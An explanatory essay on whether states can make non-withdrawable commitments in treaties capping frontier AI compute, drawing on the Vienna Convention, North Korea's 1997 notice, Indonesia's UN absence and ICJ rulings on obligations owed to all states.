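# Whether states can make non-withdrawable commitments in treaties on frontier AI

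## Treaties, the right to leave them, and limits on frontier AI

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, whether it is called a treaty, convention, protocol or covenant. Its parties are the states that have consented to be bound and for which it has come into force. In most large treaties, a government signs first, and the state becomes a party only when it ratifies later, sometimes after a vote in its legislature.

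States can usually leave treaties they have joined. Withdrawal, or denunciation, is a unilateral act by which a party ends its participation, normally through written notice. The treaty continues among the remaining parties, whereas termination ends it for everyone. If a treaty has only two parties, one state's withdrawal also ends it, as happened in June 2002 when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. Suspension puts the parties' duties on hold but leaves the treaty in place. In 2007, Russia suspended its part in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which caps tanks, artillery and aircraft. It remained a party in name until it withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO members in the treaty then suspended it on their side.

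The general rules on withdrawing from treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China acceded to it in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, though the State Department treats much of the text as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally observe them and accept them as law. American and Chinese lawyers arguing about withdrawal from an AI treaty would therefore start from much the same rules, most of which are defaults that the treaty can override. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Negotiators may write in a short notice period, a long one or an express ban on withdrawal. If they write nothing, the Convention presumes, with exceptions, that there is no right to withdraw.

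### What a treaty would restrict, and why exit matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Inspectors cannot count capability the way they count missiles, so proposals for limits focus on what a developer needs to build such a system.

The usual candidate for a treaty limit is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act imposes extra duties above that threshold, whereas a treaty ceiling would forbid exceeding it. The operations run on many thousands of specialised chips in one place, which the parties to a treaty could register, inspect and perhaps cap. Research is harder to monitor than hardware. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer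 operations, so a ceiling will become less effective over time unless the parties lower it or also restrict some research. One target for such restrictions is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to halt it.

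States already restrict chips, but they do so against each other rather than jointly. Washington has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips in third countries, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. These controls are national policy, which Washington can tighten or drop on its own. They also affect the incentive to leave a future treaty, because a state that buys its chips abroad would have more reason to fear for its supply if it left than a state that makes its own. Gulf News reports that Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen model on in-house chips and that DeepSeek is said to be using Huawei's. How close this brings China to self-sufficiency is in dispute. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who is not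 a neutral judge, thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind" in building their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

For comparison, in January 2017 the United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific states, before ratifying it. The other eleven signed a revised version in March 2018 and have traded under it since. Both sides lose some trade after such a withdrawal, the losses build up over years, and a later government can reverse the decision.

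Each party to a limit on frontier AI benefits from the restraint of the others. Suppose five states with large data centres agree to a ceiling and one of them leaves. If they set the ceiling for fear of losing control of a dangerous system, the remaining four would still face that danger even if they complied fully. If they set it to keep any rival from pulling ahead, the four would now be falling behind. Either way, each has a reason to leave too, and the race resumes. Rejoining would repair little, because the new model already exists, its holder can copy its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the people who built it still know how.

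This argument assumes that the departing state has the chips, electricity and engineers to build a frontier system, and most states don't. Their departure would matter mainly if they then hosted another country's or company's data centres. The amount of warning other states get also matters. Breakout time is the time a state would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to leave or cheat. If a state gives twelve months' notice, honours the treaty throughout and only then begins six months of work, the others have eighteen months to react. If it cheats, they have at most six months, minus the time they take to notice. Negotiators can lengthen the notice period by changing the treaty's text, but to lengthen breakout time they have to change who holds which chips.

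### Three meanings of "non-withdrawable"

People may mean quite different things by a commitment that a state cannot leave. Suppose a state joins a treaty with a compute ceiling and, some years later, notifies the other parties that it is leaving and will start a training run ten times over the limit.

If a state has no legal right to leave the treaty, its notice of withdrawal has no effect and it remains a party. A training run that the treaty prohibits is then a breach, and the other parties may respond in the ways the law allows. The state may still go ahead with the run, but it cannot do so lawfully. That may matter a great deal to its own courts, officials and allies, or very little.

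Alternatively, a state's notice of withdrawal may take effect but leave a particular duty in force. The state gives up its vote and its share of the inspectorate's budget, but it must still, for instance, never exceed the ceiling with chips it acquired under the treaty. That duty might rest on a clause written for the purpose or on a rule of general international law that applied to the state anyway.

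Leaving may also be lawful but gain the state nothing. If its chips cannot run a large job without a licence that the parties issue jointly, the state may legally start such a job but has no hardware that can run it. The other parties could also be ready to respond in ways that wipe out the advantage of leaving.

A treaty can have a legal bar on withdrawal without making exit futile, and the reverse is also possible. For example, it could forbid withdrawal forever but leave every party able to break out in a month, or let parties leave on ninety days' notice but make leaving useless. In the strict sense, a non-withdrawable commitment is a treaty duty that a party cannot end by giving notice. This includes both the legal bar and the duty that survives withdrawal. Both are promises, and their value depends on what happens to a state that breaks them. Futile exit depends on engineering or strategy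 rather than law, and on nobody finding a way around it. Who may complain of a breach is a separate question, since a state can owe a duty to every other state in the world and still have the right to end it on notice.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty limits frontier AI. The closest is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cap compute or capability. It does not cover national defence, parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and research on systems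 not yet in use is largely exempt.

Article 35 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI lets any party leave at any time, without giving reasons, by notifying the organisation's Secretary General. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a state whose notice arrives on 10 January is out on 1 May. The European Convention on Human Rights, by comparison, requires six months' notice and bars withdrawal in a state's first five years as a party. Three months' notice may be tolerable in an agreement about how governments use AI, but in a treaty that capped compute it would add little to the warning that breakout time already gives.

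The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is even further from being a treaty. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), so it makes no promise to another state. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and the Associated Press described it that day as an accord to "self-police".

American and Chinese officials held a first round of dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to keep exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) records. The channel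 could be useful if, for example, American AI agents strayed into Chinese infrastructure and Washington needed to show that it had not ordered an attack. But it does not restrict what either side builds, and its value depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers on each side, questions that an investor, Stephen Wu, raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

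Describing the limits of the September deal, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and gave it as his reason for not opening the technology up to China.

Trump's tone changed in November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, he announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when they would be set up or how. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent added that the leaders had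 agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

That last understanding is the closest the two have come to a substantive rule, but its content is unclear. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term). Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The Vienna Convention applies only to written agreements. Its Article 3 accepts that an unwritten agreement may have legal force, but there is no sign that either leader meant to take on a legal duty, and there is no text to establish its terms. In any case, the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI rather than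 what anyone may build, which is what a frontier treaty would cover.

The November round of the US-China AI dialogue was scheduled for the 27th, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unknown whether the meeting took place or what came of it. On 4 December the Chinese foreign ministry attacked American chip controls as a "technological iron curtain". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

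Many people are asking for restraint on AI, but fewer are asking for a binding treaty. In September Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Aguirre welcomed such calls but asked for something more practical. He proposed licensing, liability, a halt to the most dangerous work, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from the market, all measures that each country would take by itself. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) see an urgent need for international legal efforts to regulate AI.

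Most of the demand for an agreement between states comes from outside government. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, have drafted a treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures backed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, a deadline they are about to miss. Ministers at a New York forum that Aguirre's institute co-sponsored in September 2026 asked for a legally binding instrument, but on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons.

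Trump has given the clearest refusal. At the UN in September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, in the same week as the "joint guardrails", he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may see no contradiction with the guardrails, since a bargain between two leaders is not a global regime. Before the summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him readier to talk to Beijing. Trump said in September that this lead is why he will not slow down.

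## Treaties that give no right to leave

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty under its terms or with the consent of all the other parties. A state that seeks their consent must first consult any states that have ratified the treaty but are not yet parties.

Article 56 applies when a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving it. A party to such a treaty may not withdraw unless it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

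### The dispute over what silence means

The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Convention, debated this rule in 1963 and could have adopted the opposite one. On the traditional view, no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the others. The European powers had set this out in the Declaration of London in 1871, after Russia repudiated part of the peace settlement of the Crimean War. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the British lawyer in charge of the Commission's draft, doubted in his *Second report on the law of treaties* (1963) that this was still a general rule. He had found that modern treaties on trade and technical matters usually let the parties leave on notice. When such a treaty had no exit clause, he thought the negotiators had probably just overlooked it.

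His draft therefore sorted treaties by type. Parties could leave trade treaties, alliances, and treaties on technical cooperation or arbitration by giving twelve months' notice. Boundary, peace and disarmament treaties would last until the parties agreed to end them. For any type he had not listed, he kept the traditional rule, "more from respect for the authorities than from any deep conviction".

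Most of Waldock's colleagues disagreed with him, as the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 689th meeting* (1963) shows. Erik Castrén of Finland drew the opposite conclusion from the same practice, arguing that if states usually write an exit clause when they want one, they must mean to exclude exit when they leave it out. Manfred Lachs of Poland pointed out that some treaties benefit one party at once and the other only years later, so a free right to leave would let the first party take its benefit and withdraw before the other received anything. Radhabinod Pal of India supported Waldock. He preferred to "keep the front door open a little" rather than have states use the back door, since they had repeatedly disregarded the Declaration of London when it clashed with their practical interests.

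Roberto Ago of Italy suggested moving the lists into the commentary and asking in each case what the parties had intended. The Commission largely followed him. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), a party could leave a treaty that had no exit clause only by establishing that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal. The type of treaty was only one piece of evidence of that intention. Most governments approved, according to comments the International Law Commission (1966) collected. The Netherlands observed that negotiators seldom forget the subject of withdrawal and normally avoid it on purpose, sometimes because they cannot agree. The United States welcomed the rule against unilateral exit and wanted any intention to permit such exit to be clear.

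At the Vienna conference that adopted the Convention, Britain proposed what became the second exception, which lets a state leave if the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The British delegate, Sir Francis Vallat, said he had in mind treaties that were "intrinsically temporary in character" even though they had no end date. UN lawyers relied on this remark thirty years later. The exception means that Article 56 combines Castrén's presumption with a small part of Waldock's scheme.

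### North Korea's notice of 1997

The main test case is North Korea's 1997 notice of withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the UN treaty that protects such things as free speech and fair trial. The Covenant has no exit clause, and no party had given notice to leave it before. North Korea's better-known departure, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, raises other questions because that treaty has an exit clause. North Korea had joined the Covenant in 1981 and had sent one report to the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts who monitor compliance. The next report was due in 1987 and had still not arrived after 17 reminders, according to *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* (Evatt, 1998), whose author sat on the Committee at the time.

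On 21 August 1997 another UN body, the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, voted 13 to 9 for a resolution that criticised North Korea's record and asked for the missing report. North Korea had warned that it would withdraw if the resolution passed. Two days after the vote, its foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, gave notice. In his letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Notification de la République populaire démocratique de Corée* (1997), he called the withdrawal an act of self-defence that no international rules or procedures could restrict.

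The UN's lawyers replied in a memorandum on 23 September. They relied on Article 56 of the Vienna Convention as customary law, because North Korea was not a party to the Convention, which in any case does not apply to earlier treaties. The rule's status as custom was less obvious than they suggested. In 1963, Shabtai Rosenne of Israel had told the International Law Commission that practice was confused and that its members were making new law. By 1997, though, states had had nearly thirty years to accept the rule.

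The lawyers had strong evidence of what the parties intended. The drafters of the Covenant seem never to have discussed withdrawal from it, but they did let states withdraw from two related complaints procedures. A state that accepts the Covenant's optional procedure for complaints between states can cancel its acceptance by notice. The Optional Protocol on complaints by individuals, which the same negotiators wrote at the same time, has an exit clause, and so do the 1965 convention against racial discrimination and the European Convention on Human Rights. It is hard to believe that negotiators who knew of these clauses left one out of the Covenant by accident.

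The lawyers' argument about the nature of the treaty was weaker. They wrote that human rights treaties express universal values from which there should be no retreat, but they had just cited human rights treaties that states may leave. They also relied on Waldock's lists, which the Commission had dropped from its text.

They concluded that North Korea could leave only if all the other parties agreed. They also considered whether a change of circumstances could justify leaving, but North Korea had not claimed one. North Korea answered that it had no difficulty with the Covenant itself and demanded that its critics declare the resolution null and void. In November it confirmed its position, and the Secretary-General sent the papers to all the parties with his view that withdrawal did not appear possible without their unanimous consent. There were 140 parties by the time Evatt wrote, and she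 thought it highly unlikely that they would all agree.

The Human Rights Committee went further than the lawyers in its *General Comment 26* (1997). It repeated the argument that the neighbouring treaties show the omission of a withdrawal clause was deliberate, and added that the Covenant, which turns the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into treaty law, is not temporary in the way that would imply a right to leave. It also reasoned that the rights in the Covenant belong to the people living in a state's territory, who keep them whatever their government does later. The Committee concluded that international law does not permit a party to withdraw, and it did not mention release by unanimous consent. If the rights belong to the people, it is hard to see how other governments could give them away. A ceiling on compute gives individuals no comparable rights, so lawyers defending an AI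 treaty could borrow the argument about deliberate omission but probably not the one about individual rights.

Neither document is a court judgment. According to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights*, North Korea resumed reporting in late 1999, after it became clear that it could neither withdraw nor get the resolution annulled. It replied to the Committee's findings in 2002 and then stopped. Its third report was due in January 2004 but had not arrived by 2021. North Korea had not formally taken back its notice of withdrawal either, and 38 North suggests that it no longer considers itself a party. The legal bar on withdrawal may have helped bring about a few years of reporting, but any effect on how North Korea treats its people is much harder to find.

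The same rule had more effect in the Netherlands. In 1987 the Committee decided two discrimination cases that would have required the Dutch to change their social security laws considerably, and the government considered leaving the Covenant. Evatt reports that it dropped the idea after receiving a legal opinion that it could not leave. She adds that treaties rank above ordinary legislation in Dutch law, which may have influenced the decision.

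### The UN Charter and Indonesia

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause either, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites it as an example of an agreement without conditions for ending it. But the Charter is a poor precedent for a treaty that nobody may leave. The delegates who adopted it at San Francisco in 1945 left the clause out for psychological reasons, as Waldock records. They also adopted a declaration that it was not the purpose of the organisation to compel a member to stay if exceptional circumstances made it feel that it had to withdraw. Under Article 56, this declaration is very strong evidence that the parties intended to allow withdrawal.

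The founders of the World Health Organization left out a withdrawal clause because they wanted every country to belong, but they declared that a member need not stay if an amendment it could not accept changed its obligations. One state, the United States, also reserved a general right to leave when it joined. It relied on that reservation in January 2025, when it gave a year's notice.

Only Indonesia has tried to leave the UN itself. At the start of 1965 it announced that it would withdraw if Malaysia, with which it was in conflict, took a seat on the Security Council, and three weeks later confirmed this by letter. The Secretary-General noted the decision and hoped that Indonesia would resume "full cooperation". In September 1966, after a coup attempt and a transfer of power in Jakarta, the new leadership said by telegram that it would. The president of the General Assembly proposed to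 treat the absence as a pause in cooperation rather than a withdrawal, nobody objected, and Indonesia took its seat again.

By treating Indonesia as if it had never left, the UN's members avoided having to decide whether a member may leave. This was easy because Indonesia had gained nothing during its twenty months away that the others needed to undo. If a state left an AI treaty for twenty months and returned with a model trained above the treaty's ceiling, the other parties could hardly agree to act as if it had never left.

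### An AI treaty with no exit clause

Suppose the same five states with large data centres have a treaty with a compute ceiling, a register of chips and an inspectorate, but no clause on how long it lasts or how a party may leave. In the fourth year, one of them gives twelve months' notice that it will leave, citing Article 56.

Unless the negotiating record helped them, lawyers for a state that wanted to leave would concentrate on the nature of the treaty. They would argue that the treaty is temporary by nature, because better training methods will make any numerical ceiling obsolete within years. They would add that arms control treaties usually contain an exit clause. Finke surveys a range of arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds that they mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal has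 been reached. Waldock classed disarmament treaties as lasting indefinitely. But in August 1963, little more than two months after the International Law Commission debated his lists, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The lawyers would argue that governments that have so often kept a way out of arms control treaties cannot have meant to give it up here without saying so.

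The other four would draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, as Castrén did. They would argue that governments that routinely write exit clauses into arms control treaties must have left this one out deliberately, as others did in the 1977 convention against modifying the environment as a weapon. If the ceiling is obsolete, they would say, the parties should revise it rather than withdraw.

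The departing state would also gain nothing by arguing that the five meant the ceiling to last only until, say, researchers had found reliable ways to control advanced AI. Under Waldock's draft, a treaty with a limited purpose stayed in force until it no longer had that purpose to serve, and no party could leave before then by giving notice. Lachs's point also applies, because the departing state has had four years of inspectors' reports on its rivals' data centres.

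The four have the stronger argument. The departing state has to show that its exception applies, and Vallat's explanation of the British amendment was narrow. But a determined government could still plausibly claim that it was acting lawfully, and small details in the record might decide the question in its favor. If most of the treaty dealt with joint research, it would look more like the technical cooperation agreements that Waldock thought a party could leave. It might also help if the US Senate, when it approved the treaty, had declared its understanding that the President could withdraw from it, and the other four had not objected. In his replies to governments, which the International Law Commission published, Waldock accepted that a unilateral statement to which nobody objects may in certain circumstances be evidence of a common understanding.

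Unless the five had agreed on a tribunal, nobody could settle the question authoritatively. Even if the departing state was right, it would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the Council of Europe's AI convention and the four months that Finke recommends. Leaving out an exit clause may therefore be a reasonable choice for negotiators who cannot agree on one.

An express ban on withdrawal is still safer. The five could write, "No Party may denounce this Treaty or withdraw from it." Nobody could then argue that they had intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied a right to it, and a party could withdraw only with the consent of all the others under Article 54. A clause stating only that the treaty is of unlimited duration would be a weaker safeguard, because Vallat's exception was meant for treaties of indefinite duration, and many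 treaties with such a clause also allow withdrawal.

Few treaties ban withdrawal. The best example Waldock could find of a lasting treaty was the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which stays in force until India and Pakistan ratify another treaty to end it. In April 2025 India announced that it was holding the treaty "in abeyance", but it did not claim to withdraw.

If one of the five refused an express ban on withdrawal, the others could get some of the benefit by voting down an exit clause on the record. In 1958, the UN conference on the law of the sea voted 32 to 12 against an exit clause for the conventions that restated existing law, and 25 to 6, though with 35 abstentions, against one for a new convention on fishing. Instead, the conventions gave parties a right to request revision after five years.

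The parties to an AI treaty would need a way to revise it, since they would have to keep lowering the ceiling. If they did this by majority vote, states in the minority would probably ask for a right to leave, as they did at the World Health Organization. If they required unanimity, any one state could block a reduction and let the ceiling lose its effect.

### Whether a state can give up the right to leave

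The French jurist Émile Giraud, whose study of treaties Waldock discusses, raised the objection from sovereignty. He argued that states are free not to join a general treaty, so logically they should be free to leave it, and that there is no point in making such treaties into a kind of prison.

Grigory Tunkin of the Soviet Union answered him in the International Law Commission that a state's freedom to make an agreement does not imply a freedom to drop it, because binding the parties is the essence of an agreement. The Permanent Court of International Justice had taken a similar view in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by promising to do or not do something, since the right to make such promises is an attribute of sovereignty.

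States already make promises that they cannot cancel on notice, for example when they fix a boundary. The Vienna Convention voids some treaties, such as those that one state extracts by the illegal use of force and those that conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule of general international law from which no treaty may depart. But no peremptory norm guarantees a right to leave treaties, so a ban on withdrawal is valid. A state that accepts such a ban gives up the power to decide alone to leave, but it does not promise to stay bound forever. Herbert Briggs, the American member of the Commission, found the concept of perpetuity "offensive to the legal mind", and Waldock agreed that no treaty is perpetual in the full sense, because the parties can always end it together.

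A treaty with no right to leave lets one government bind all its successors, on a technology that may look quite different in ten years. This is a democratic objection to such treaties, but every long treaty binds later governments to some degree, and the Dutch tolerated this. A later legislature may also be able to override the treaty in domestic law, as Congress can by passing a statute, but the country would then breach its duty to the other parties.

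The more serious worry is that a state that cannot leave may violate the treaty instead. Finke expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in other fields, and warns that they are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. Giraud thought it better to release a state that feels thwarted by a treaty, since it is unlikely to apply the treaty loyally. This matters a great deal for frontier AI because a state that leaves openly gives the others warning. If a ban on withdrawal turned an open departure into a hidden breach, the other parties would lose the whole notice period, plus the time they took to detect the breach. They should therefore want such a ban only if their inspectors have a good chance of catching a prohibited training run early.

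## Obligations owed to all states rather than traded between them

If one of the five states secretly trains a model above the ceiling, someone has to be entitled to object. Traditionally, only the state injured by a breach had that right under international law. If country A mistreated a merchant from country B, only B could complain. Under that rule, a sixth party with no large data centres could not object to the training run unless it could show an injury of its own, even if it feared the new model as much as the other four states did.

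Lawyers now recognise two broader categories of obligation. A state owes an obligation *erga omnes* ("towards all") to the international community as a whole, so any state may object to a breach. It owes an obligation *erga omnes partes* to all the other parties to a treaty together, so any party may object, even if the breach has not harmed it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, developed both categories in a series of cases, none of which was about leaving a treaty.

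### Who may complain of a breach

In 1966 the ICJ still took the narrow view. Ethiopia and Liberia had accused South Africa of imposing apartheid on South West Africa, now Namibia, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate. The judges split seven to seven, and the court ruled, on the president's casting vote, that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

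The ICJ took a different approach four years later in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Belgium sought reparation from Spain for Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. The ICJ rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one because it was for Canada to take up a wrong done to a Canadian company. In passing, it distinguished duties that one state owes another over the treatment of its nationals from duties owed to "the international community as a whole". It said that every state has a legal interest in protecting the rights involved in the second kind of duty because those rights are so important. Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

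The outcome did not depend on this passage, which many lawyers read as an apology for the court's 1966 decision. The judges did not explain what a state could do with its legal interest, and later in the judgment they observed that the worldwide human rights treaties did not let a state act for victims who were not its nationals. More than forty years later, Féliz de Jesús (2012), in *Obligations Erga Omnes as Multilateral Obligations in International Law*, still found little agreement on what these duties imply, how they come about or how to identify them.

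In 2009 Belgium brought a stronger case, against Senegal. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, had lived in Senegal since he lost power in 1990. The 1984 Convention against Torture requires a party that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to investigate him and, if it does not extradite him, to submit the case to its prosecutors. Years had passed without Senegal prosecuting or extraditing Habré. Some of his accusers were Belgian citizens, but none had been Belgian at the time of the alleged crimes, so it was doubtful whether Belgium had suffered any injury.

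In July 2012 the ICJ held that a party to the Convention against Torture needs no special interest to bring a claim under it. All the parties share an interest in preventing torture and denying torturers a refuge, so each owes these duties to all the others, and any of them may demand compliance. The judges also reasoned that if a special interest were required, in many cases no state could bring a claim. They ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay or extradite him, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar convicted him.

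The Gambia, in West Africa, had even less connection with the events it complained of. In 2019 it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. According to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation backed the case. Myanmar argued that the only state with a plausible injury was Bangladesh, to which more than 700,000 Rohingya had fled. But Bangladesh had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that barred it from suing without the other side's consent. In the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), fifteen of the sixteen judges held that any party to the convention may invoke another's breach, regardless of whether Bangladesh could sue.

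The dissenter on this point, Judge Xue Hanqin of China, had also dissented in the Senegal case. She accepted that every party had an interest in compliance but did not think this gave each one a right to sue. She reasoned that it would be odd for the Convention against Torture to let states opt out of the ICJ's jurisdiction if its parties had meant each of them to be able to sue the others. Her colleagues were not persuaded, but negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid the argument by specifying who may bring a claim.

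In its merits judgment of 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judgment deals separately with the remedies The Gambia could request. The International Law Commission had proposed a rule on such remedies in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which set out what follows when a state breaks its obligations. Under Article 48, a state that has suffered no injury may demand that a breach of a duty owed to all stop and not be repeated. It may also claim reparation for the victims or other beneficiaries of the duty. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), Jane Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out that the Commission regarded the claim to reparation as partly a development of the law. They describe state practice as scarce to non-existent, as Myanmar had argued.

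The court nevertheless ordered reparation at The Gambia's request, the first time it had done so for a state that was not itself injured. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026), Myanmar must allow and facilitate the safe return of the Rohingya and the reunion of separated families, and pay compensation where restitution is impossible. The judges left the amount to a later phase, as Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) notes. They also refused to order Myanmar to give citizenship to all Rohingya. The Gambia itself receives nothing. If the same rule applied to an AI treaty, the sixth party could ask a court to declare the training run illegal and also to order restitution, which might mean deleting the model.

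A state suing over such an obligation would still need a court with jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue because the Genocide Convention sends disputes between its parties to the ICJ. In 1995 Portugal lost a case against Australia over the resources of East Timor, which Indonesia then occupied. The court agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination is owed to all states, but it could not judge Australia without judging Indonesia, which had not accepted its jurisdiction. If an AI treaty had no clause giving a court jurisdiction, most of its parties would have to complain through their diplomats.

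The court's climate opinion of 23 July 2025 extended both categories beyond atrocities. The UN General Assembly had asked what duties states have to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what follows if they breach them. The court answered that states owe the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment *erga omnes*, because all states have an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Parties to the climate treaties, including the Paris Agreement, owe their treaty duties *erga omnes partes*. Any state may therefore invoke a breach of the customary duty, and any party may invoke a breach of the treaties, but a state that has suffered no injury cannot claim reparation for itself.

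The advisory opinion is not binding, but it was unanimous. It is more useful to lawyers working on frontier AI than the torture and genocide cases, because it concerns a danger that a few large economies do most to create and other countries cannot avoid.

### Whether a party must perform when others do not

A state's right to complain does not settle whether it must itself keep to the treaty. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British lawyer who prepared the International Law Commission's work on treaties before Waldock, examined this question. His *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (Fitzmaurice, 1959) lists continued performance by the other parties among the conditions that international law implies in all treaties. But in his 1957 and 1958 reports he had explained that treaty duties vary widely in how far they depend on other parties' performance.

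A reciprocal obligation is a duty that two parties owe each other and that either may withhold if the other does not perform. Suppose ten states agree to admit each other's citizens without visas. The treaty is in effect a set of two-way agreements, so if Peru starts turning away Chileans, Chile can demand visas from Peruvians while still admitting citizens of the other eight states without them.

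An interdependent obligation is a duty each party performs on condition that all the others do. Disarmament is the standard example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, and each government accepted its limit in return for limits on all the others. If Japan had exceeded its limit, Britain could not have responded by exceeding its own towards Japan alone, because any extra British battleship would also have affected the balance with the United States.

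An integral obligation is a duty each party must perform whatever the others do. For example, a state may not commit genocide even if another party has done so. The ICJ described the Genocide Convention this way in a 1951 advisory opinion, which Kritsiotis quotes at length in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*. The judges wrote that the parties to such a convention have no interests of their own in it, only a common interest in its purposes, so one cannot speak of a "perfect contractual balance between rights and duties".

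Integral duties are different from duties owed to all. Fitzmaurice, by then a judge of the ICJ, voted with the majority against Ethiopia and Liberia in 1966. He evidently thought a state could be bound to perform a duty regardless of others even if few states could complain of its breach. Every party can also have a stake in a duty that is not integral. The other four naval powers would have had good reason to object to an extra Japanese battleship, even though their own restraint was entirely conditional.

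### What a material breach allows the other parties to do

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention attaches a different consequence to each of Fitzmaurice's kinds of duty, though it does not use his labels. It applies only to a material breach. By the Convention's definition, as Kritsiotis explains, a party commits one if it repudiates the treaty without a ground the Convention accepts, or if it breaks a rule that the treaty needs in order to achieve its aims.

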